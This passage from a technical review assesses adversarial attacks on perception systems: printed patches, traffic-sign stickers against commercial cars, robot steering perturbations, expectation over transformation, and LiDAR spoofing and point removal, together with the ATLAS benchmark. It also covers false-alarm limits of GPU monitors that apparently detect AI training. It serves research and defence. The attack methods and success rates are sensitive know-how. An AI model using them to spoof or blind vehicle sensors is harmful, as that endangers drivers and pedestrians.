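The actual rate could be much higher or lower, because the estimate is based on a single event. The 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.54 false alarms an hour per GPU, or 5,400 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. For text generation, Kimpson saw no false alarms but had less than half an hour of data from the test day, so the upper bound is 6.3 an hour per GPU. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, most of them generating text, there could be up to 63,000 false alarms an hour.

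Suppose inspectors could handle one false alarm a day across all 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU could then cause only one every 27 years on average. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor was this reliable, inspectors would need about 720,000 GPU-hours of declared work without a false alarm. That is three days of recording on every GPU, which is feasible for a large data centre but far more than any experiment so far has recorded. Raising the decision threshold would not help much, because the highest scores for declared work are close to the lowest scores for training.

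Training a large model occupies many GPUs at once, so inspectors might do better to investigate only when a large share of a group of chips raises alarms together. Independent false alarms would rarely coincide, but a software update could change every chip's current at the same time. None of the three studies tested such a rule.

Results from one chip also may not apply to others. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single H200, supplied by the same company, and Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari provide some evidence that detectors can transfer between chips. When they trained on eight types of GPU and tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99 per cent. But detectors trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, whereas the biggest AI models require many machines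 working together.

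## How digital scores compare with physical trials

A digital score can be useful even if it differs from the physical success rate. A buyer choosing between two products needs the score to rank them in the right order. An engineer fixing a product needs it to fail on the same inputs in digital tests as in physical trials. A certifier needs a digital success rate that physical attacks of the same kind will not exceed. A score can meet some of these needs but not others. If digital attacks succeed twice as often as physical ones on every system, the ranking is correct and the digital rate is an upper bound, but half the digital failures would not occur in physical trials.

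Most researchers who have run the same attack both digitally and physically have used cameras, because a patch is easy to print. There is less evidence for other sensors.

### What printing does to a patch

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches to hide five objects from two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They pasted each patch into an image, then printed the patch on a professional printer costing about $35,000, stuck it on the object and photographed the object from half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one, so the printed patch had about a quarter of the digital patch's effect.

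The patches can also be compared by how many objects they hid, which average confidence does not measure. If a detector reports only objects with a confidence of at least 0.5, the digital patches hid two of the ten (the cup and the potted plant from YOLOv3), and the printed ones hid none. YOLOv3's confidence in the plant was slightly higher with a sticker on it (0.87) than without one (0.81).

Biton and colleagues measured colour differences and noise in the camera and its surroundings as two possible causes of the gap between digital and physical results. On average, 99.3 per cent of the pixels in a photographed sticker differed in colour from the digital patch, by up to about 221 on a scale of 0 to 255. To measure noise, they photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds under controlled conditions. From one photograph to the next, 78 per cent of the pixels changed, by up to about 75.

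The 99.3 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of printing, since most pixels would have changed anyway. The sizes of the largest changes suggest that colour is the bigger problem, although slight misalignment between the two images could also produce large differences. Neither measurement shows how much each cause weakened the patch. A tester could find out by adding the recorded colour errors to one copy of the digital patch and the recorded noise to another, then running the detector on both.

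### Whether digital tests rank attacks and systems correctly

Printing can weaken some attacks more than others, so the attack with the highest digital success rate may not be the most dangerous physically. *STROKE* (2026) provides a small example. The attack it introduces fooled an image classifier on 99 per cent of images digitally, but on 46 per cent when a phone app classified what its camera saw. An older attack, IMPACT, succeeded on 85 per cent digitally and 52 per cent physically. The physical test was preliminary and the six-point gap could be chance, but the new attack's 14-point digital lead had disappeared.

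Tests on paper ballots provide much more data. Some proposed vote-counting systems use a classifier to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble, and a dishonest printer could change its answer by adding a faint pattern to the ballot. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports on 144,000 adversarial examples that the researchers printed and scanned. The most effective attacks on paper differed from the most effective digital ones. On paper, an attack with an ℓ1 budget did the most damage to three of the networks.

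Classifiers can also rank differently in digital and physical tests. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that two networks, VGG-16 and Twins, were highly vulnerable to digital attacks but not especially vulnerable after printing. A simpler classifier, a support vector machine, was vulnerable in both tests. According to the study, the dots a printer uses to imitate grey, misalignment in the scanner, and changes in the range of brightness can all add noise that destroys a perturbation. The scanned images also went through noise-removal software that the researchers had left out when they calculated the attacks. An attacker who included it might do better, and the two rankings might then agree more closely.

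The ballot tests are also evidence against using success curves to convert results from one perturbation budget to another. In a digital test, a larger budget cannot help the defender. But when the perturbed images were printed and scanned, two of the networks sometimes resisted larger-budget attacks better than smaller-budget ones.

Physical attacks are hard to compare fairly in outdoor trials. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PADetBench* that the camera angle and shadows are never quite the same in two trials, and that both affect the result. They therefore compared 23 physical attacks on 48 object detectors in a driving simulator, where they could test every attack under the same weather, light and viewpoints. But only physical trials can establish whether the simulated ranking holds on a road.

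Researchers do not always report physical trials in enough detail to compare them with digital scores. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives digital scores for its patch and seven alternatives on three detectors. It states that the patch has high success rates in the physical world but publishes only example photographs, which are not enough to check whether the digital ranking holds for printed patches.

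### Attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition

A perturbation that still works after printing must also fool a complete product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; NDSS 2025) tested three published attacks that use stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign. The tests covered four recent car models from leading brands. The researchers treated the cars' software as a black box and designed the stickers using two public detectors.

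One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times. Two combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, so the overall success rate was 6.7 per cent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models the attacks were not designed for.

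| Attack | Success rate in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the attack with the best published score never worked, though two successes are too few to establish a new ranking. Both successes were against the same car, and only on stop signs. Three failed drives are also weak evidence about any one combination, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Both results can be true, because success against one car is weak evidence that an attack will work against another.

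The researchers propose that memory explains much of the low success rate. They tested four cars by showing a sign to each one while it was stationary for one to three seconds, hiding the sign for up to a minute, and then driving the car past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent recognition throughout the approach.

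Suppose the car has m separate chances to recognise the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability f. The chance of hiding a real sign is fᵐ, and the chance of making the car see a false one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. Here m = d/(vt), where d is the distance over which the car can see the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time but creates a false one 97 per cent of the time. A test that averages over video frames would score both attacks at 50 per cent.

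Wang and colleagues let f vary with distance and multiply the results. RP₂ succeeded on 56.8 per cent of frames against a public detector whose details the attacker knew. Between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, however, it succeeded on only 10 per cent of frames, so the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6 per cent. The change of measure also reversed the ranking of SIB's two attacks. Its hiding attack scored higher than its false-sign attack by frames, but over a whole approach the estimates were 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for false signs.

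The formula treats the car's chances to recognise a sign as independent. A sticker that works from 20 metres probably tends to work from 15 metres too, so the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher than the estimate. Memorising signs also cannot explain which cars resisted the attacks, because the one car that did not memorise stop signs resisted all six attacks on them, while the car that the attacks fooled did memorise them. The researchers drove at only 5 miles an hour for safety. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with about 2 seconds at 30 miles an hour. By their formula, the slow test gave the cars six times as many chances to recognise the sign, so hiding attacks might work more often at normal speeds.

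### Whether the same perturbations cause failures

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared simulated and physical failures one perturbation at a time. A neural network steered a small wheeled robot around a track using images from the robot's camera. Each perturbation added random noise to up to ten circular spots, covering less than a tenth of the image. A search program generated 600 perturbations designed to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels.

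The researchers chose 60 of these for the real robot: 30 that had driven the simulated robot off its track and 30 that had not. They ran each perturbation twice in the simulator, because its results vary, and once on the robot. Comparing every simulated run with the corresponding physical run gives 120 comparisons:

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 | 61 |
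| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The simulator's precision, the share of its predicted failures that also occurred in the physical trials, was 95 per cent (58 of 61). Its recall, the share of physical failures that it predicted, was only 67 per cent (58 of 86). Each perturbation appears twice in the table, so the 28 missed failures involve between 14 and 28 different perturbations. Of the 60 perturbations, 43 drove the real robot off the track.

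Recall depends on how the researchers chose their sample. Half of the 60 sampled perturbations had caused failures in simulation, compared with about 70 per cent of the full set. If the rates in each row of the table held for the full set, recall would be about 82 per cent. The second row is more informative for a safety decision, because it shows that the real robot still left the track 47 per cent of the time when the simulation ended safely.

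Part of this gap comes from the tracks rather than the perturbations or sensors. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the perturbations would work on both, but the difference makes it harder to tell how well a simulation of the real track would have predicted the physical results. The times at which the simulated and real robots left the track had a correlation of 0.62, so the simulator gave some indication of which perturbations were most severe.

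Researchers can also simulate the place where the attack will happen. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photograph an object and its surroundings from many positions and use software to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. They then attach a digital copy of the patch to the object's surface and generate images from any viewpoint. To check the method, they stuck printed patches on seven objects, such as road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each. For every photograph, they generated an image from the same camera position. They also tested the overlay, a common shortcut that distorts the flat patch to suit the viewpoint and pastes it into the image.

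The table shows how often each version made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label. An angle of 0 degrees means the camera faces the patch directly.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
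| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay's overall success rate is only 6 percentage points higher than the real patch's, but that is because large errors in both directions partly cancel out. Close to the object and at a steep angle, the overlay succeeded 60 per cent of the time, while the real patch almost never did. In six of the other seven rows, the overlay succeeded less often than the real patch.

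AdvScene's results were much closer to the printed patch's within 3 metres, but beyond that it overstated the patch's success. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to distant objects occupying few pixels, which makes flaws in the reconstruction matter more. They report 99.3 per cent consistency, but this figure compares only the overall success rates. Two tests can both succeed 45 per cent of the time while failing on different photographs, so a table like the one for the robot would be stronger evidence.

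### Optimising over expected transformations

An attacker who knows that printing, distance and angle will distort a perturbation can plan for it. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT). Ordinary PGD looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the classifier's loss on one input. EOT looks for the δ that most increases the average loss over many distorted versions of the input:

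maximise over δ: E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)], with t drawn from T.

Here L is the loss, f the classifier, y the correct label and t a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a chosen distribution T. At each step, the program draws several transformations, applies each to the perturbed input and averages the resulting gradients of the loss. It then takes an ordinary PGD step using that average.

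Suppose a patch hides an object if it lowers the detector's score by at least 3, and the camera may view the patch from any of three angles. One pattern lowers the score by 9 from the front and by nothing from the other two angles. Another lowers it by 4 from every angle. Optimizing on frontal images alone would select the first pattern, which works from only one angle. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which maximizes the average reduction across angles, would select the second, which works from all three. But if the first pattern lowered the frontal score by 15, its average would be higher and EOT would select it, even though it would still work from only one angle.

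The transformation can be an entire rendering process, which extends the method from flat images to solid objects. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a 3D-printed turtle made this way, which a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles. For a sound-based attack on an accelerometer, T would contain random timing and clock drift instead of camera angles.

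Yuan and Zhang used their reconstructed scenes to measure how much EOT helps. Patches made without it almost never worked once the camera moved away from the original viewpoint. Training with stronger transformations widened the range of distances and angles at which a patch worked, but the gains eventually levelled off. Almost all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches trained only on blur and noise, or only on a camera's loss of detail, worked barely better than patches trained without transformations.

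These results come from generated images. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested EOT on a real robot arm. They painted an object with a pattern designed to draw the arm away from its target, and averaged over the distances and angles that a camera on the arm's wrist would see. They also varied the lighting. In the table, the attack succeeds if the arm fails to reach its target. Each real rate comes from 30 trials.

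| Setting and painted object | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a soup can, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Reaching for a soup can, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Reaching for a cube, painted cube | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| Reaching for a cube, painted cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% |

The attack kept between 72 and 91 per cent of its simulated success, whereas the printed patches that Biton and colleagues tested kept about a quarter of their effect on confidence. The two studies used different targets and measures, so EOT may not fully explain the difference. With 30 trials, chance could explain the drops in the first two rows but probably not the larger ones in the last two. Simulated success rates were slightly higher in the second setting, even though it was harder for the attacker in the physical trials.

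EOT prepares a perturbation only for the conditions in T. When Lee and colleagues used a screen to cast constantly changing light on the scene, the physical success rate fell to 50 per cent in both settings. Steady bright or dim light had much less effect. The object's shape also limits success. In simulation, a flat patch drew the arm towards it nearly as often as a solid object did when the camera faced it directly (73 against 78 per cent). At viewing angles of 60 to 70 degrees, the patch's rate was 15 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the solid object, because a flat surface seen from the side takes up little of the image.

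A tester who uses EOT must therefore justify the choice of T, and should measure success under transformations not used to train the attack. Biton and colleagues avoid this choice by projecting the pattern onto the real object, photographing it and adjusting the pattern until the detector fails, so the distortions are real. Their method requires a stationary object, a suitable surface and a projector with a clear line of sight.

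### Whether resistance to small perturbations is a bound

A certifier might accept these errors if they always overstated the danger, but they went in both directions. For printed patches and painted objects, digital success rates were higher than physical ones. But the overlays often understated the effect of a printed patch, and the robot left its track in many cases that had passed in simulation. These tests at least modelled the attack that researchers later tried. A score for small ℓp perturbations is even weaker evidence of how a classifier will handle an attacker who makes large changes to a small area.

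In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether defences against small perturbations also protect against physical attacks. One defence was adversarial training, which teaches the network to label training images correctly after they have been perturbed using projected gradient descent (PGD). The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. The attacks were stickers on a stop sign and patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition.

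Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both worked well against the attacks they were designed for. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, an undefended face classifier had an accuracy of 1.7 per cent, while one version of adversarial training kept it at 83.8 per cent. Against adversarial spectacles, no version of adversarial training stayed above 40 per cent once the attack was strong enough, and randomised smoothing fell below 20 per cent. On attacked stop signs, the best adversarially trained network scored under 50 per cent and the best smoothed one slightly over 60.

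Physical attacks make large changes to a small area, whereas the digital attacks used in training make small changes across the whole image. The spectacle frames cover 6.5 per cent of the image. If the attacker changes every value in that area by 100, the ℓ∞ norm is 100, far above the training budgets of 4 to 32. The ℓ2 norm is about 9,900, roughly three times the norm from changing every value in the image by 8. Training with a much larger ℓ∞ budget does not solve the problem, because it lets the attacker rewrite the whole picture. When Wu and colleagues trained traffic-sign networks with a budget of 32, the networks mislabelled more than 90 per cent of unaltered images.

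Their remedy was to train against a different attack. The attacker can place a rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with almost any pattern. To find a damaging rectangle, the program slides a plain grey one across the image, keeps the position that most increases the loss, and then runs PGD on the pixels inside. A faster version tries only the positions where the gradient is largest. The network then trains on the resulting images.

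With this training, the traffic-sign network kept more than 90 per cent accuracy under the sticker attack, or about 85 per cent with the faster search, and still recognised every unaltered stop sign. The face classifier also withstood patches that covered a fifth of the image. Neither network had seen spectacle frames or stickers in training, so the robustness generalised beyond one attack shape. But the test set contained only 40 stop signs, and the face classifier distinguished only ten people.

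Wu and colleagues simulated all of these attacks on digital images. They argue that their results are therefore a lower bound on accuracy under real attacks, because a real sticker also has to work after printing and from different viewpoints. This argument is reasonable for stickers similar to the simulated ones, if the search found nearly the worst pattern. It does not cover an attacker who projects light over the whole sign or replaces it with a poster. A later paper on a different defence, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), also uses the rectangle attack on digital images to test physically realisable attacks. Both studies thus use the simulated rectangle in place of physical trials, and neither study included photographs of a printed one.

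Training against ℓp perturbations does not always fail in this way. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on malware detectors found such training could protect against attacks that real malware authors could carry out. Whether it helps depends on how closely the training perturbations resemble what the attacker can do. For an accelerometer, the counterpart of the rectangle would be a short stretch of readings, or one whole axis, that the attacker can set to any value within the sensor's range.

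## LiDAR spoofing: from measured attacks to benchmark scores

Researchers have measured what spoofing hardware can do to real LiDAR sensors and used the measurements to build a digital benchmark. Scores on this benchmark should be better evidence about spoofing than scores for arbitrary small perturbations, but how much better depends on which measurements it uses and whether they hold for other sensors and for moving cars.

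### How attackers add and remove points

A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after time Δt, the surface is at distance d = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light. A delay of 200 nanoseconds corresponds to a distance of 30 metres. Each measurement becomes a point, and the points from one sweep form a point cloud, which an object detector searches for objects such as cars and pedestrians.

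*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains that a spoofer uses the same physical channel as real reflections, so it needs no contact with the sensor. To create a false point 10 metres away, the attacker must make a pulse arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires in that direction. An error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. The attacker therefore has to detect the LiDAR's own light, work out where it is in its scan and predict when it will fire next.

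An attacker can place a false point anywhere along a beam but not off it, so reaching 6,000 beams gives control of 6,000 distances, not all 18,000 coordinates of the points. Each distance can still change by tens of metres, far more than a small perturbation budget would allow.

An attacker who times pulses well can also hide an object by moving its points so close to the LiDAR that the sensor discards them as unreliable. High-frequency removal (HFR) is a cruder method that requires no knowledge of the scan pattern. The attacker sends pulses to the receiver at a much higher rate than the LiDAR fires its own. Nearly every measurement then picks up a false return at a random distance, so the points no longer form the object's shape.

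### From ten points to thousands

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces how quickly injection improved. The first attack, in 2015, relayed the LiDAR's pulses back to it and could only create objects farther away than the attacker. In 2017, another team used predicted timing to place about 10 points closer to the sensor. Cao and colleagues later injected 60 points, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reached about 200, although *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) gives that last figure as 140.

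A car directly ahead normally produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. Attackers who could inject only 200 points had to find sparse patterns that a detector would mistake for a car, so they depended on weaknesses in the detector. That changed when *PLA-LiDAR* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reached 4,200 points. Sato and colleagues then used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points across over 80 degrees, enough to reproduce a complete car. A detector that reports a car from those points is labeling its input correctly, like the activity classifier that labels a forged walking rhythm "walking".

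Individual forged points missed their intended distances by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between sweeps. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) alters the LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, and Zhang and colleagues credit the attack with injecting 16,000 points.

### What newer sensors change

Almost all the early experiments attacked one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato and colleagues compared it with other models and could inject a pattern of their choice only into the VLP-16. Even its successor, the VLP-32c, prevented this. It fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance.

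Many newer sensors randomise the time between pulses, which stops an attacker from predicting the next one. The Hesai XT32 instead uses pulse fingerprinting. It appears to send pulses in pairs and accept only returns with the same gap between them. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and neither blocks every false return. Sato and colleagues fired without synchronisation and injected 19,182 points into a Livox Horizon and 3,203 into a RoboSense Helios, but only 113 into the XT32. They injected only 28 into an Ouster sensor, mainly because they had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength, so that result is not evidence of a good defence.

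### Bench, outdoor and moving-vehicle trials

In a bench trial, the LiDAR and the spoofer stand still a few metres apart. Outdoor trials add sunlight and real vehicles, and if the target is moving, the attacker must also keep the beam on a small sensor as it approaches. Earlier trials by other teams attacked vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside spoofer that tracks a LiDAR by its infrared light from up to 110 metres away. They also developed adaptive HFR, an attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scans the object to be hidden. The attack overcame the pulse fingerprinting on two Hesai sensors, the XT32 and the AT128.

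| Removal trial | Sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bench, adaptive HFR | XT32 | 96% of points removed within a 20° sector |
| Outdoor, parked car 12 m away, adaptive HFR | XT32 | Car undetected 98% of the time |
| Human-driven car at 60 km/h, HFR | Livox Horizon | Pedestrian undetected in 96–100% of frames at 20–70 m |
| Self-driving vehicle at 5 km/h, HFR | VLP-32c | Vehicle hit an inflatable car |

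In the last trial, the vehicle ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car without an attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in its LiDAR data. Spoofing a wall takes less precise control than spoofing a car, which may be why the wall attack worked on a sensor that does not let an attacker inject chosen patterns. The spoofer had also injected about 1,000 points into the same sensor model on a car travelling at 60 km/h, but no trial combined high speed with automated driving.

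The moving trial of adaptive HFR on the AT128 is harder to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. In the table, we assume that the published success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

| Distance to pedestrian | Undetected, attack at 60 km/h | Undetected, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 27% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 72% | 50% |
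| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 50–70 m | 100% | 0% |

The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but it made no visible difference between 20 and 30 metres, the last stretch in which a car at 60 km/h could still brake in time. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at short range to a receiver that often failed to detect the LiDAR's light, which kept the spoofer from firing. The Livox trial is stronger evidence because its detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack.

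### How ATLAS simulates the attacks

ATLAS, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, applies simulated attacks to the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from the robotaxi company's cars. It contains twelve attacked versions of each of 195 drives, with more than 460,000 point clouds in total. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds and alternates between 32 clean sweeps and 32 sweeps with a scheduled attack, switching about every 3.2 seconds.

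Six versions contain a phantom car. The software takes the LiDAR returns from a real car elsewhere in the dataset and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle, up to 3 metres to either side. The point budget is 100–200 (easy), 300–500 (medium) or 500–1,000 (hard), all well below the 4,200 points of PLA-LiDAR. The phantom stays either at a constant position relative to the vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside, or at a fixed place on the road. The software drops any false point that would lie behind a real surface and deletes real points that the phantom would hide.

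The other six versions remove points from a sector centred on a real car. The sector is 16 degrees high and between 10 and 60 degrees wide. Each point inside it disappears with a probability taken from the AT128 trials by Sato and colleagues:

| Sector width | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

For each sweep, the software also decides at random whether the spoofer fires, using success rates at different distances from the moving-vehicle trials.

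Zhang and colleagues score an attack by comparing the detector's boxes with the true box of the phantom or the hidden car. For each comparison, they divide the volume the two boxes share by the total volume the boxes cover. An injection succeeds if any predicted box scores at least 0.7 against the phantom's box, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box reaches 0.7 against the hidden car's box.

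This is a demanding standard for a match. If a detector's box is the right size for a 4.5-metre car but is 80 centimetres off along the car's length, the overlap is just under 0.7. In the injection tests, that counts as a failed attack, although a vehicle would probably brake for a phantom in either position. In the removal tests, the same error counts as a successful attack, even though the detector has found the car. The criterion therefore tends to understate the danger of injection and overstate that of removal. In their 2023 tests, Sato and colleagues counted any overlap as a detection, so their success rates are not comparable with those from ATLAS.

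### Success rates for nine detectors

Five of the nine detectors work on a single sweep, and one of those also uses camera images. The other four combine 4 to 32 sweeps. In the table, the clean score is a standard measure of detection accuracy out of 100. The other columns are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The injection column is for the hard budget, with the phantom fixed on the road.

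| Detector | Sweeps used | Clean score | Injection | Removal, 10° | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 90% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 84% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 87% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 85% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 84% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
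| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 72% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 73% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 68% | 99% | 50% |

With the easy budget, phantoms fixed on the road succeeded 14 to 23 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for those that kept pace with the vehicle. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms had confidence scores above 0.7, so a stricter decision threshold would not have filtered them all out.

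The 20-degree removal results are of little use for judging the detectors, because a detector can hardly find a car with no points in the current sweep. The detectors differ when some points remain. Removing 90 rather than 98 per cent of the points cut the attack's success rate against PTT from 79 to 51 per cent. Small errors in the hardware measurements could therefore change the benchmark's scores considerably.

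Combining several sweeps gave less protection than one might expect. With a 40-degree sector, attacking only the latest sweep hid the car from CenterPoint-4f about 47 per cent of the time, and attacking all four hid it about 90 per cent of the time. The rate fell to about 15 per cent when only the previous three were attacked. PTT recovered just as abruptly, despite its much longer memory. A physical spoofer that misses a sweep would therefore immediately lose much of its effect on these detectors.

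### Why stronger detectors accept more phantoms

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that detectors that score better on clean data tend to resist removal better but injection worse. When they ranked the nine detectors by resistance to each attack, a linear fit between the two rankings explained 87 per cent of the variation.

In their table, the number of sweeps seems to matter more than the clean score. All four detectors that combine sweeps were easier to fool with injected phantoms than all five that do not, and harder to fool by removal in the 10-degree and 60-degree tests. DSVT scores almost as well as MSF-4f on clean data, but its results under attack are close to those of the weaker single-sweep detectors. CenterPoint allows the most direct comparison because it was tested with both one sweep and four. Using four raised injection success from 32 to 45 per cent and lowered removal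 success from 77 to 59 per cent. However, the nine detectors are not independent evidence, because PTT and both versions of MSF use CenterPoint-4f as their first stage.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different cause, a common training method called ground-truth sampling. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the points of labelled cars from one scene and paste them into others, sometimes in places where a real LiDAR could not have seen them. Detectors may learn to classify a car-shaped group of points as a car even when it does not fit the scene, and those that learn best from this training would detect the most phantom cars.

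They tested this indirectly by adding a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM. LOT predicts which parts of the surroundings should be occupied, compares the prediction with the current data and filters out doubtful points before detection. The versions of PHiM with and without LOT were both trained on a twentieth of the Waymo data. LOT raised the clean score from 49.0 to 54.3 and slightly lowered removal success at every sector width, for example from 86.8 to 82.3 per cent at 60 degrees. But injection success rose in five of the six tests, and by an average of 2.4 percentage points across all six. Zhang and colleagues argue that accumulated errors in memory cannot explain the rise, because LOT works within a single sweep. They consider training on pasted objects a more likely cause.

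That evidence only weakly supports the training explanation. A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted objects and attack both versions. ATLAS also makes its phantoms much as the training method does, by pasting recorded cars into new scenes. If training on pasted objects makes detectors vulnerable, the effect could be smaller for real spoofed points, whose positions jump between sweeps.

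A simpler explanation is that some detectors need less evidence before they report a car. Such a detector will still find a car that has lost most of its points, but it will also report a phantom car made of only a few points. Sato and colleagues saw this trade-off in 2023 when they compared versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on different datasets. The versions trained on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. They were much easier to fool by injection, and much harder to fool by removal, than the versions trained on data from Waymo or Baidu's Apollo driving system. Comparing the nine ATLAS detectors at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the pattern comes from this difference in sensitivity.

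### What the simulation leaves out

ATLAS combines measurements from different sensors. Its injection attacks assume that the attacker can choose the pattern, which Sato and colleagues achieved only on the VLP-16. Its removal rates come from the AT128, the easier of two sensors to attack over wide angles. On the XT32, adaptive HFR removed 96 per cent of points in a 20-degree sector but only 38 per cent in a 60-degree sector; ATLAS assumes 90 per cent for the wider sector. Its recordings come from Waymo's own LiDARs, which the company does not sell and Sato and colleagues could not test.

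The injection tests include neither the placement errors that Sato and colleagues measured nor any timing randomisation. An attack counts as a failure if the box is displaced by more than 80 centimetres. A 35-centimetre jump is nearly half of that, so realistic errors might lower the success rates.

The removal score covers only sweeps in which the simulated spoofer fires. If it fires in half of them and hides the car in 95 per cent of those, the ATLAS score is 95 per cent, although the attack hides the car in only about 48 per cent of all sweeps. The score also includes cars that the detector would have missed without the attack, which may favour more accurate detectors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their rankings against real spoofing hardware.

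### Timing defences

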